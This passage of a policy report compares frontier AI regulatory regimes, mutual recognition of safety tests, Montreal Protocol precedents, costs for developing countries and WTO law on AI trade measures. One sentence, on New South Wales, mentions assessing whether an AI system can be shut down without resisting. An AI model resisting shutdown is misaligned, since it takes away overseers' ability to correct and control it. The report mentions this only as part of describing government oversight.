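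Comparing outcomes avoids these problems, since it doesn't matter how a country achieves safety. But catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence. GovAI counted 375 model releases between 2018 and 2026, none of which is known to have caused a catastrophe. If each had carried a 0.8 per cent chance of causing one, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of no catastrophe. At about 47 releases a year, the same risk would mean a catastrophe every two to three years on average.

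A clean record is also weak evidence of which of two regimes is safer. Suppose each release carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 under one regime and 1 in 1,000 under the other. After 375 releases, the safer regime would have a clean record 96 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent, so most of the time nobody could tell them apart by their results. Outcomes are also hard to attribute to one country, because a model trained under one regime can cause harm under another.

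Assessors could count smaller incidents instead. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These counts depend on how many people use AI and how carefully anyone looks for failures, so a country with honest reporting would appear less safe than one without it. Reporting rules are also weak. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only three set both a deadline and a penalty, and none required reporting near misses. India's guidelines propose a national database where reporting carries no penalty, to encourage people to come forward. Tying recognition to the number of reports would give governments a reason to discourage reporting.

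Under the enforcement test, assessors would examine the regulator's record. They would read its files on recent models, ask which releases it delayed and why, and check whether it treats the country's leading developer like the others. This is close to FATF's effectiveness grade, and it needs far less data than comparing outcomes. But it rewards activity, so a regulator could score well by fining small firms for missing paperwork while leaving dangerous models alone. A regulator that is new, or whose developers all comply, may have no cases to show. Assessors would still have to look at the law, because a regulator can enforce the wrong rules well.

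### Five regimes in December 2026

The table compares five regimes that cover some of the most capable models.

| Regime | Developers covered | Proof required before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model tests, including adversarial ones, and a risk assessment; no approval needed | Developer runs the tests; the EU's AI Office supervises | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
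| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Those whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations and meet two other conditions | Risk assessment and risk management; no approval needed | Developer; the science ministry supervises | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
| California (SB 53) | Those whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and a report on the model; no approval needed | Developer; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
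| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same as California | Published safety framework; no approval needed | Developer; a new office in the financial regulator supervises | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Begins in January 2027 |
| China (generative AI measures) | Providers of public services that could influence public opinion | Security assessment and registration with the regulator | Provider and the Cyberspace Administration | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service | Regular since 2023 |

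The regimes rank differently depending on the test. California and New York would easily pass a comparison of their rules. California and the EU would have more difficulty because, as Schwab and colleagues note, California's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", which have no direct counterparts in EU law. China would fail a comparison of rules with any of the other four.

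China would probably do best on enforcement, however. Its regulator assesses services before the public can use them and has delayed at least one, Baidu's ERNIE chatbot, while the other regimes have little or no enforcement record yet. But China's assessment mostly covers what a chatbot says, including about politics, so passing it is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon. A strict country that tested only enforcement could therefore recognise the regime whose rules differ most from its own.

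None of the five puts the full burden of proof on the developer, as an affirmative safety requirement would. China comes closest in procedure, because the developer needs clearance before launch. But the requirement covers services offered to the public, so it doesn't reach a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

The EU comes closest in substance. Its law makes developers test their models for serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice asks them not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable. But the code binds only the companies that sign it, and a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to agree that it is safe. The developer bears the burden of proof only on a narrow point. If its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it must show that the model poses no systemic risk to escape the strictest duties. A developer that fails to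 show this can still release the model under those duties.

California requires a developer to publish its safety framework, follow it and report honestly, but sets no level of risk above which the developer must hold a model back. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version closer to California's.

The penalties also differ. South Korea's maximum is so low that a large company could treat it as a minor expense. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, more than twice the $600 million that the developer in the earlier example saved by avoiding the strict country's requirement.

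### What twenty middle powers require

Most other countries require even less. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a developer at the frontier by their definition. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official sources for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded what they found in the original texts clause by clause and noted where a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

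They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law. The gap between coverage and binding law was clearest in evaluation, where only six of 136 provisions were binding. Ninety of the 136 let the organisation responsible for the model or system assess itself, and only 30 allowed for an independent assessor.

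Almost no jurisdiction legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues count two at most, and they contradict themselves on South Korea. In their findings, they list both Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's law as binding duties to evaluate, but in their abstract they say no jurisdiction outside the EU has one.

An assessor would also have to compare very different kinds of regime. Britain's AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change one. Singapore publishes voluntary testing methods. Australia relies partly on a government agency's power over its suppliers. New South Wales requires its agencies to assess AI systems before using them, including whether a system can be shut down without resisting.

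These results partly reflect the method. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that building their categories largely from the EU's law makes the EU look more complete. They recorded what the rules require, not what regulators do, so their mapping resembles FATF's technical grade but not its effectiveness grade. Even so, the gaps are too large for the choice of categories to explain.

A strict country would gain little by recognising most of these regimes in full. Few of their developers train the most capable models, and few of their regulators can stop a release, though some of the regimes have good testers.

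### An index of readiness for AI risks

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries, including the United States and China, are for the risks of frontier AI. Mutual recognition is a small part of the assessment. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers there wrote most of the report. They used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether developers must report incidents. The answers determined which of five tiers the country was placed in on each of 22 indicators. The top two tiers, S and A, mean that the country has "relatively stable arrangements".

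Across all the indicators under each heading, countries reached the top two tiers 51 per cent of the time for laws and institutions, 36 per cent for verification and compliance, and 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation. Only six of the 24 countries reached those tiers for reporting incidents, and five for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. The index requires records of action for some of its higher tiers, so the pattern of better laws than results is similar to FATF's.

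One indicator covers "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement". Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, at most seven, reached the top two tiers. Even this low figure is weak evidence of recognition, because a country can reach tier A without accepting a single foreign certificate. Tier A requires a joint investigation with another country, a ruling on a foreign AI provider, and a procedure for either cross-border complaints or market access. Membership of an international accreditation agreement counts only towards tier S, and such agreements exist mainly for ordinary products and management systems.

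The index gives no country an overall score and warns that failing to find evidence doesn't prove that a country lacks an arrangement. This avoids the diplomatic trouble that FATF's lists cause, but it also gives governments less reason to respond. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries begin by comparing methods and testing models together, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results.

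### Accepting a foreign test

Recognising test results is a smaller step than recognising a regime. The strict country still decides under its own rules whether to admit a model, but accepts a foreign laboratory's report as part of the evidence. Drug regulators already do something similar. Since 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration and EU regulators have been able to rely on each other's inspections of most medicine factories. The US agency first assessed the inspectors of each EU member state, which took several years. Each side still decides which medicines to approve.

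The EU's AI Act already allows some foreign bodies to assess high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices. Under Article 39, these bodies must meet the same requirements as European ones or an equivalent standard. The article doesn't help with frontier models, because the Act doesn't require an outside body to assess them.

Accreditation is another way to build trust in foreign laboratories. A national accreditation body checks that a laboratory has the staff, equipment and procedures to perform a particular test. The accreditation bodies of many countries evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accredited laboratories as equal to their own. A manufacturer can then use one test report in several countries. For AI, accreditation has mostly covered certificates for management systems, which show that a company has procedures for handling risk, but not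 that any of its models is safe.

Accrediting a laboratory to test frontier models would require agreement on the tests, and so far there is little. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions requiring safety tests give no threshold, benchmark or definition of failure. Only two documents in their sample, the EU's code of practice and a paper on the British institute's methods, call for "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. These tests are among the most useful for judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

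AI safety institutes from the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and elsewhere are working on common methods through a network they formed in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested models together, more to improve the tests than to judge the models. One exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on automated evaluations. Its work does not oblige members to accept one another's results.

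Joint work of this kind is necessary because two good laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same model. Suppose a model fails if it succeeds at a certain cyberattack in more than 10 per cent of attempts, and its true rate is exactly 10 per cent. A laboratory that makes 50 attempts will usually see between two and nine successes, or 4 to 18 per cent, so one laboratory could pass the model and another fail it by chance alone. Measuring the rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 860 attempts. The laboratories would also have to give the model the same tools, time and instructions, since testers who make too little effort to bring out a dangerous ability will miss it.

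### Why a test is easier to trust than a law

A test report gives limited information about one version of one model. The strict country can check the report by repeating the test, and it can, without condemning a government, stop accepting reports from a laboratory that proves unreliable. Recognising a foreign law means trusting another government's decisions about future models, including those made by its most important company. It also means accepting that government's view of how much risk is tolerable. With a test report, the strict country can apply its own limit to the same result, so a model that is acceptable in one country may fail in another.

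This narrowness is also a weakness. A test report cannot show whether the developer protects the model's weights from theft or took precautions during training, and it may no longer apply once the developer updates the model or removes a safeguard. Recognising tests also puts no pressure on a lax country's government, since its firms can comply individually.

Recognition could also create a new form of regulatory arbitrage. If a strict country accepted reports from laboratories in ten countries, developers would have a reason to choose the least thorough laboratory, and laboratories that depend on developers' fees would have a reason to test less thoroughly. The strict country could prevent this by assigning the laboratory itself and paying it from a common fee. It could also send laboratories a model with a hidden dangerous capability to see which ones find it. Accreditors already check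 ordinary laboratories in a similar way, using samples whose contents they know.

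## The Montreal Protocol, and what joining would cost developing countries

Most countries have no laboratory that could test a frontier model, and a safety club limited to those that do would be small. The Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem. Under this 1987 treaty, countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and solvents. Developing countries used few of these chemicals but were likely to use many more as they grew richer. The treaty's founders banned trade with outsiders, gave poorer members extra time to comply, and from 1990 also offered them money. Forty-six countries ratified at first, and membership became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

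### The bans and the way around them

*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets rules for four kinds of trade with states outside the treaty, which it calls non-parties. The outcomes in the table come from a 1997 OECD review, *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol*.

| Trade with non-parties | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The main CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) | No imports from 1990, no exports from 1993 | Members applied both bans |
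| Products containing them | No imports once members had agreed on a list | Members listed six groups, including refrigerators, aerosols and car air conditioners |
| Products made with them but not containing them | No imports, if members found a ban feasible | Members decided in 1993 that it was not |
| Technology for making or using them | Members discourage exports and give no new subsidies | No ban |

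Members could exempt a country that had not joined from the trade bans if they found that it was keeping to the phase-out schedule, had submitted its data and was complying with Article 4 itself, which meant applying the same bans to other outsiders. An AI club could offer a similar exemption to a government that was willing to regulate its developers but unwilling, for political reasons, to join a group led by Washington.

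Another rule gave exporting members a reason to persuade their customers to join. Each member had a limit on consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member therefore had to count all 100 towards its limit, but would count only 70 if the customer joined.

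### Ten more years, and a fund

Article 5 gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. In 1986 the United States used about 1.5 kilograms per person and India about 0.003. The delay let India's consumption almost triple by 1994 and China's almost double. Together they added about 49,000 tonnes, but the United States cut about 364,000, so total consumption still fell steeply.

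India and China refused to join without enough financial help. In London in 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, according to the fund. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by the end of 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion. The fund has supported projects in 144 countries.

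Most of the money went to countries with large amounts of the chemicals to replace. The smallest users received about $350 million, or 8 per cent of the total approved. A fund for AI safety would pay for different things, because a country with no frontier developer has no factories to convert. It needs people and institutions, which cost money every year.

Donors can also lose interest. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the treaty's expert panel estimated the funding needed for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. According to allAfrica, the members agreed on $695 million at their meeting in Kigali in late 2026, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate.

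### How much the trade ban achieved

Nobody has a reliable figure for what share of the treaty's members joined because of the trade ban. The OECD considers it "impossible to disaggregate" the ban from the other incentives, but it thinks the ban and the money together gave countries a strong reason to join.

The timing suggests that the ban was not enough for most developing countries. Members agreed on it in 1987, but apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined before the London meeting, after which membership rose quickly. However, the import ban began only in 1990 and the export ban in 1993, so the money and the penalties arrived at almost the same time and their effects are hard to separate.

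South Korea is the best evidence that the ban worked. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates also put its costs far above the help it could expect from the fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the US and European markets. It joined in 1992. The OECD lists other possible motives, including concern for the ozone layer and signs that large companies were abandoning the chemicals anyway.

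The penalty for staying out also grew with the membership, because each country that joined left outsiders with fewer places to trade. The OECD believes that the fund brought in India and China, and that almost every other country was then better off joining. It found very few documented cases of producers moving abroad to escape the rules. The trade ban may be only part of the reason, because nearly every country had joined the treaty and producers had few places to move to.

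Companies also had reasons to support the protocol. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that US producers expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign rivals to face the same ones. Some were also developing substitutes that they could sell abroad once other countries banned the old chemicals. An AI developer under strict domestic rules might likewise want a club that holds foreign rivals to the same rules. The sales motive has no obvious equivalent in AI, unless developers can get customers to pay for safety.

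### The ban that members gave up

Manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards and freeze food, so the treaty's founders had considered banning goods made with the chemicals even if none remained in the finished product. In 1993 the expert panel reported that laboratories could find traces in some goods, at high cost, but that solvents used on electronics left nothing to detect. The range of products was also huge, and the panel concluded that the cost of detection would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the members concluded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the question regularly.

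In 1997 members added trade rules for methyl bromide, a pesticide, but did not even ask for a study of goods made with it. Inspectors had practically no way to tell whether a farmer had used the pesticide.

This is the closest precedent for banning goods made with uncertified AI, and it is discouraging. The ozone panel had to look for only a few known chemicals, some of which left traces, whereas a model that an engineer consulted may leave none. The precedent is more encouraging for a ban on products that contain a model, since members did ban refrigerators that contained CFCs. But they never drew up lists of products containing the chemicals they added later, because the main producers had joined by then and the effort no longer seemed worthwhile.

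The electronics Korea worried about were mostly made with CFCs but contained none. A ban on such goods was still only a possibility when Korea joined, and members abandoned it a year later. The threat may therefore have worked before anyone had checked whether members could carry it out. An AI club couldn't count on this happening again, because any government considering its threat could read the 1993 decision. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, and a ban on everything made with noncompliant AI would be open to the same objection.

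### What an AI club would ask of a country without a frontier developer

A club modelled on the proposals so far would expect each member to pass a law, set up a regulator, test models, accredit laboratories, track advanced chips and report incidents. The table gives an invented budget for these tasks in a poor country with an annual GDP of $10 billion.

| Task | What the country would need | Cost per year |
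|---|---|---|
| Law | Lawyers to draft the rules and keep them up to date | $0.2 million |
| Regulator | 20 staff to license data centres and deal with breaches | $1.2 million |
| Evaluators | 10 specialists and the computing time they use | $3.5 million |
| Accredited laboratory | Equipment, audits and comparison tests | $1.0 million |
| Chip tracking | A registry and two inspectors | $0.4 million |
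| Reporting | An office for incidents and returns to the club | $0.4 million |
| Total | | $6.7 million |

The total is close to what Canada committed to its AI safety institute in 2024, which was C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Britain started its institute with £100 million, and Congress gave the US institute $10 million for 2024. A regulator that also licensed developers would cost more.

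The poor country could probably find $6.7 million, which is 0.07 per cent of its national income. Hiring the ten specialists would be harder, since anyone able to test a frontier model could earn many times a civil servant's salary abroad. Two-thirds of the budget goes on evaluators and a laboratory to examine models that nobody in the country is building.

Even a simple duty such as reporting data can be too much for a small administration. By August 1997, 113 of 161 countries had reported their 1995 data on ozone-depleting substances, and only 43 had reported their 1996 data. Better-equipped governments also have gaps. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, four in five bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology.

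### What exclusion might cost

The nearest evidence on exclusion comes from rules against money laundering. Two IMF economists, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when the Financial Action Task Force puts a country on its grey list. That would be $760 million for the country in the example. Not all of this would be lost income, because much of the money would have been loans that the country had to repay. Some of the estimated fall may also be due to other problems that deter investors from listed countries, although Kida and Paetzold tried to control for them.

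An AI club would probably do less damage than grey-listing. Banks everywhere are cautious about grey-listed countries because the banks' own regulators may punish them for handling dirty money, and that caution also affects legitimate transactions. Exclusion from an AI club would mainly affect chips, cloud services and data-centre investment. A poor country has little of these to lose today, though it may hope for more.

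The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimated in 2022 that the EU's carbon border charge could cost Mozambique about 1.6 per cent of GDP, mostly through its aluminium exports. This may be too high, because the estimate came before the EU had settled the rules, which for aluminium count only emissions from the plant, not those from generating its electricity. The European Commission found that poorer exporters face only minor effects, which may be true on average but not for a country that depends on one smelter.

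The AI equivalent might be a country whose economy depends on software and office services. Suppose a firm there builds an accounting program around an American model that has passed every test. A ban on AI products from uncertified countries would exclude the program because of where the firm is based. Under a fairer rule, entry would depend on who trained the model, so the program would be allowed in.

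In the example, joining costs so little that even a small penalty for staying out would exceed the cost. Compliance would cost $6.7 million, while a loss of 0.08 per cent of GDP, one-twentieth of the Mozambique estimate, would come to $8 million. But the government has to pay for compliance from its own budget, starting now. The loss consists largely of data centres and businesses that never arrive, and nobody lobbies for them. A government may therefore stay out even when the country as a whole would gain from joining.

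### Lighter duties without a loophole

The club could reduce the cost by asking less of countries that only use AI. They would keep a list of their data centres, forbid unlicensed training and report serious incidents. They would not need the evaluators or the laboratory, which would cut the example budget from $6.7 million to $2.2 million. The exemption would end when a country began to host large amounts of computing power, much as Article 5 covered only developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person a year.

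The threshold would have to be low. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing thresholds of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for data centres and 10²⁴ operations for models. A thousand of these chips, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, so an exempt country could host a frontier run in a data centre just small enough to escape a licence. With 100 chips the same run would take about ten months, long enough for an inspector to notice. A developer could still divide the work among several exempt countries, so their registries would have to share information about customers.

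The ozone treaty's later deadlines for developing countries caused problems. Rich countries could still legally make some chemicals for poor ones and trade in recycled supplies, and smugglers hid new CFCs among these shipments. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that the ten-year delay made the treaty unstable, and DeSombre still thought in 2000 that large developing countries might refuse to phase out the chemicals when their deadline came. The fund reports that developing countries have since completely phased out CFCs, halons and several other chemicals.

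That outcome is only partly reassuring for AI, because extra care elsewhere cannot make up for one dangerous model. The duty to prevent unlicensed training would therefore have to apply from the first day.

African governments also complained in 1997 that imports of used refrigerators and other products containing CFCs kept them dependent on outdated technology that would be expensive to replace. The protocol's members responded with recommendations but no binding rule. AI developers could likewise sell models with fewer safeguards in countries that require less of them. Christoph argues, in work that Schwab and colleagues cite, that a developer can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, at little extra cost. An exemption should therefore reduce a government's work without changing what developers owe users in that country. A country with no developers would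 benefit from joining if it were guaranteed the same documentation and safeguards as richer members.

### Sharing regulators, money and access

Countries could also pool the expensive work. If 100 of them each set up an institute on Canada's scale, the total cost would be about $700 million a year, more than five times the $128 million the Multilateral Fund has approved in an average year. Ten regional institutes would cost about $70 million a year. The East African Community already has a joint aviation safety agency, and by 1997 the ozone treaty had seven regional and sub-regional networks of officials from more than 80 countries.

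A shared regulator still needs national law to enforce its decisions. Inspectors in a regional capital may find an unlicensed training run, but only the country where it is happening can send the police to stop it. The club would also have to decide whether to punish all the countries in a region if one of them ignored the inspectors. Suspending only that one seems fairer and gives its neighbours a reason to keep using the shared regulator.

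The club could go further and offer monitoring as a service, with its own staff watching data centres for governments that asked. This would suit the poorest members, but it would give foreigners detailed knowledge of a country's computing. This was less of a problem under the Montreal Protocol, because the four international agencies that helped governments write their phase-out plans learned little that anyone wanted to hide.

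Members could also offer compute or access to models. Past bargaining suggests that the terms would matter as much as the offer. Developing countries wanted ozone technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the treaty gave them "fair and most favourable conditions", a much weaker promise. Delivery could also be slow. By June 1997 the UN Development Programme had spent $62 million of the $158 million in its ozone portfolio. If an AI club withheld chips from day one but took five years to deliver its help, poor countries would face the penalty long before they received the help.

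### Who would write the rules

Some of the strongest objections from developing countries concern who makes the rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, the South African rector of the United Nations University, warns of a two-tier world in which some countries and companies control AI and others must follow rules they did not set. He thinks countries with little regulatory capacity could govern AI by adopting international technical standards instead of building complex systems of their own. That would help only if those countries took part in writing the standards, and he worries that standards bodies may reflect the priorities of a few.

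Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, document how international AI governance pushes aside the priorities of the "Global Majority", a term for countries outside the rich West. They see national and regional strategies as the most practical answer. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty supports their complaint. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, of which five were Latin American and the others were rich. No African or South Asian state took part, and Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee only in 2025, after it had finished the text.

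Schwab and colleagues rank the duties that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting for AI providers among the most demanding in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. A club that judged such countries against a standard written in Washington or Brussels might ask some of them to replace stricter rules with weaker ones.

The ozone treaty's remedy was to give developing countries votes. At first, two-thirds of members, representing at least half of the chemicals consumed, had to support a change to the phase-out schedule. Since 1990 the two-thirds has had to include majorities of both developed and developing countries. A change binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it, though in practice members decide by consensus. The fund's executive committee has seven seats for each group, and a vote passes only with two-thirds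 of both.

An AI club that copied the original rule and weighted votes by computing power could change nothing without the United States, which has most of the world's compute. The later rule would give more influence to countries that only use AI. But if the other group contained only the United States and China, the two countries that build frontier models, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If China did not join, the United States would be the group's only member. The club could avoid this by widening the group, perhaps to include countries that make chips or host large data centres.

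Developing countries got votes because they had bargaining power. India and China had almost 40 per cent of the world's population, and CFCs from their future refrigerators could have cancelled out the rich countries' cuts. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries could have used this position to get more money than they did. In AI, countries without frontier developers have less bargaining power, since staying out would not by itself make anyone's models more dangerous. Their strongest sources of leverage are large markets, such as India's, and sites and electricity for data centres that a careless developer might want to use.

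## WTO law on shutting out products from countries with weaker AI rules

The Montreal Protocol required its members to treat outsiders' goods worse than one another's, which the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally forbid. No government brought a trade dispute over it, and once nearly every country had joined, few were left to bring one. An AI safety club would start with many more potential complainants, because any of the WTO's 166 members, including the United States and China, can ask a panel of trade experts to rule on another member's trade measures.

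### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO has one set of rules for goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and another for services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Which one applies to an AI model depends on how the customer gets it. Chips are goods, and so is a car with a model built into its brakes. A customer who sends questions to a model on a server abroad is buying a service. Downloaded weights are the hardest case, because software sold on a disc is a good but WTO members have never agreed whether it is still a good when downloaded. Some products combine a good and a service, such as a car that uses a foreign server while it drives.

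Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a legal appendix to their certification plan that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI, since no agreement mentions it. They assume it does, citing a dispute over China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings. China said it had meant only physical recordings, but in 2009 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, ruled that the promise also covered recordings sent over the internet. By that reasoning, a country that opened its market for computer services in the 1990s would have trouble arguing that its commitment excluded language models.

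| Rule | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of WTO members | An advantage for one country's product must go to like products from all members | The same for like services, apart from exemptions a country listed when it joined |
| Equal treatment of foreign and domestic suppliers | Applies to all products once they have entered the market | Applies only in sectors a country has promised to open |
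| Limits on quantity | No bans or quotas on imports or exports; tariffs only up to each country's agreed maximum | No quotas in sectors a country has promised to open |
| Technical requirements | Must not restrict trade more than necessary, under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade | Licensing rules must be reasonable and objective |

A ban on AI from uncertified countries would break the first rule whichever column applied. Countries in a free-trade agreement may favour one another only if the agreement covers substantially all their trade, and a club for AI safety would cover very little of it.

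### Comparable, but not identical

A country that breaks one of these rules can still win if its measure falls under an exception. Under Article XX of the GATT, the measure must serve a listed aim, such as protecting human life or health, and the country must apply it without arbitrarily discriminating between countries or using the aim as cover for protectionism. The GATS has a similar exception. In the three best-known disputes, the defending country met the first requirement but not the second.

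The most important case for an AI club is *US–Shrimp*. A US law banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to use devices that let sea turtles escape the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could protect turtles caught far from its coast, because the same species swim through US waters. But it ruled against the way US officials had applied the ban. They had demanded essentially the same programme as the US one, rejected shrimp caught with the right device if it came from an uncertified country, and given Caribbean suppliers years to adapt but Asian suppliers only months.

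The United States then agreed to accept any foreign programme "comparable in effectiveness" and offered to negotiate with all the countries concerned. Malaysia sued again and lost in 2001.

A safety club could therefore require a foreign regime to be as effective as its own, but could not require it to copy the club's rules. The EU could not reject South Korea just because its strictest duties start at 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁵. The EU would have to show that the higher threshold lets dangerous models through, since a country that relies on an exception has to prove that it qualifies. The club would then have to compare the results of different rules, which is hard to do for AI.

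The ruling on turtles also helps a club because a model's dangers cross borders, as the turtles do. A country with strict AI rules could therefore argue that it has a stake in how foreigners train models it never imports.

### Public morals

*US–Gambling* began when Antigua and Barbuda complained about US laws against online betting. In the 1990s the United States had promised to open its market for "other recreational services", apparently without realising that this covered gambling. The Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero. In 2005 it accepted that the laws protected public morals and public order, but found that the United States had not shown that they applied equally to American companies that took bets on horse races. A country with strict AI rules would lose in the same way if it banned unlicensed foreign models but let its own leading developer rely on voluntary commitments.

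In *EC–Seal Products*, Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on products from seals, which the EU justified by citing the public's moral objection to cruel hunts. The Appellate Body accepted this justification in 2014 without requiring the EU to prove a measurable risk. This could matter for AI, because nobody can calculate the chance that an untested model will cause a disaster. A government could argue that its people think it wrong to sell such a model. It would need evidence of what the public believes, and its argument would be weak if the country freely sold untested models of its own.

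The EU still lost, because its exemption for Inuit hunters mostly benefited those in Greenland and the EU had done little to help Canadian Inuit qualify. A club that offered lighter duties to poor countries would need to avoid this mistake. It could, for example, exempt every country with few advanced chips, but probably not a list of friendly countries chosen by its founders.

### Security

The GATT also lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues quote this wording in support of their plan but leave out the GATT's limits on such action. Unless the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, it must be taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each country decides for itself whether its action qualifies.

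WTO panels have ruled both for and against governments that restricted trade on security grounds. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one had existed since 2014. Russia won because it could then choose its own response, as long as the response was a plausible way to protect its security. In December 2022 other panels ruled against the US tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The United States had cited excess global production, which the panels found was not an emergency in international relations.

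On this reading, a club could probably use the security exception against a rival but not against a friendly country. The United States could claim an emergency in its relations with China, but it would struggle to argue that the lack of a Swiss licensing law for frontier models created one with Switzerland. A club that wants members needs its penalties to work mainly on countries like Switzerland. Its members might reply that a dangerous model is a security threat whoever trains it, but the panels asked about relations between states, and the danger from a careless company is a separate issue.

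### Export bans on chips

The GATT forbids bans on exports as well as imports, so refusing to sell chips to non-members also needs an exception. China's experience with limits on mineral exports suggests that such a refusal would be hard to defend on safety grounds alone.

China limited its exports of materials such as bauxite, coke and zinc, and later of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, which manufacturers use in electronics and steel. The United States, the EU and others challenged the limits at the WTO and won both cases, in 2012 and 2014. China argued that some of the limits reduced pollution, but it could not show how. It also argued that it was conserving scarce resources, but the exception for conservation requires matching limits at home, and the rulings found that China's quotas mainly favoured its own manufacturers, which could still buy the materials. China dropped the rare-earth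 quotas in 2015.

A chip club would face the same suspicion, since its own developers could keep buying chips while foreign developers could not. The club's best answer would be to require every buyer, at home or abroad, to meet the same safety conditions. Belfield's suggestion that governments apply the chip rule to their own companies would therefore make his agreement easier to defend. The United States, which does not require this of its own developers, would have to rely on the security exception. That exception suits controls on China but not the Diffusion Rule's caps on Poland and Israel.

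An export tax is easier to justify than an export ban, because the GATT does not limit the level of export taxes for most countries. But the GATT does require equal treatment, so a tax only on exports to non-members would still need an exception. The US Constitution forbids export taxes.

### Three designs

Suppose the lax country has two AI developers. One tests nothing, and the other voluntarily meets all of the strict country's requirements. The strict country is considering three measures.

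A country with strict AI rules could ban all AI from a country with lax ones, as the International AI Organization's members would. This breaks the rule on equal treatment, so the strict country would argue that the ban is necessary to protect life. According to Trager and colleagues, a panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The lax country would propose the obvious alternative of testing each model before sale.

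The strict country could reply that testing imports does nothing about dangerous models that the lax country never exports. This is a good argument, but it means the purpose of the ban is to change another government's laws. *US–Shrimp* suggests that this can be lawful. It is harder to justify excluding a careful developer in the lax country, who is in the same position as the fishermen who used the right device and were still turned away. Admitting developers that prove their models safe would make the ban much safer legally, but it would put less pressure on the lax country's government.

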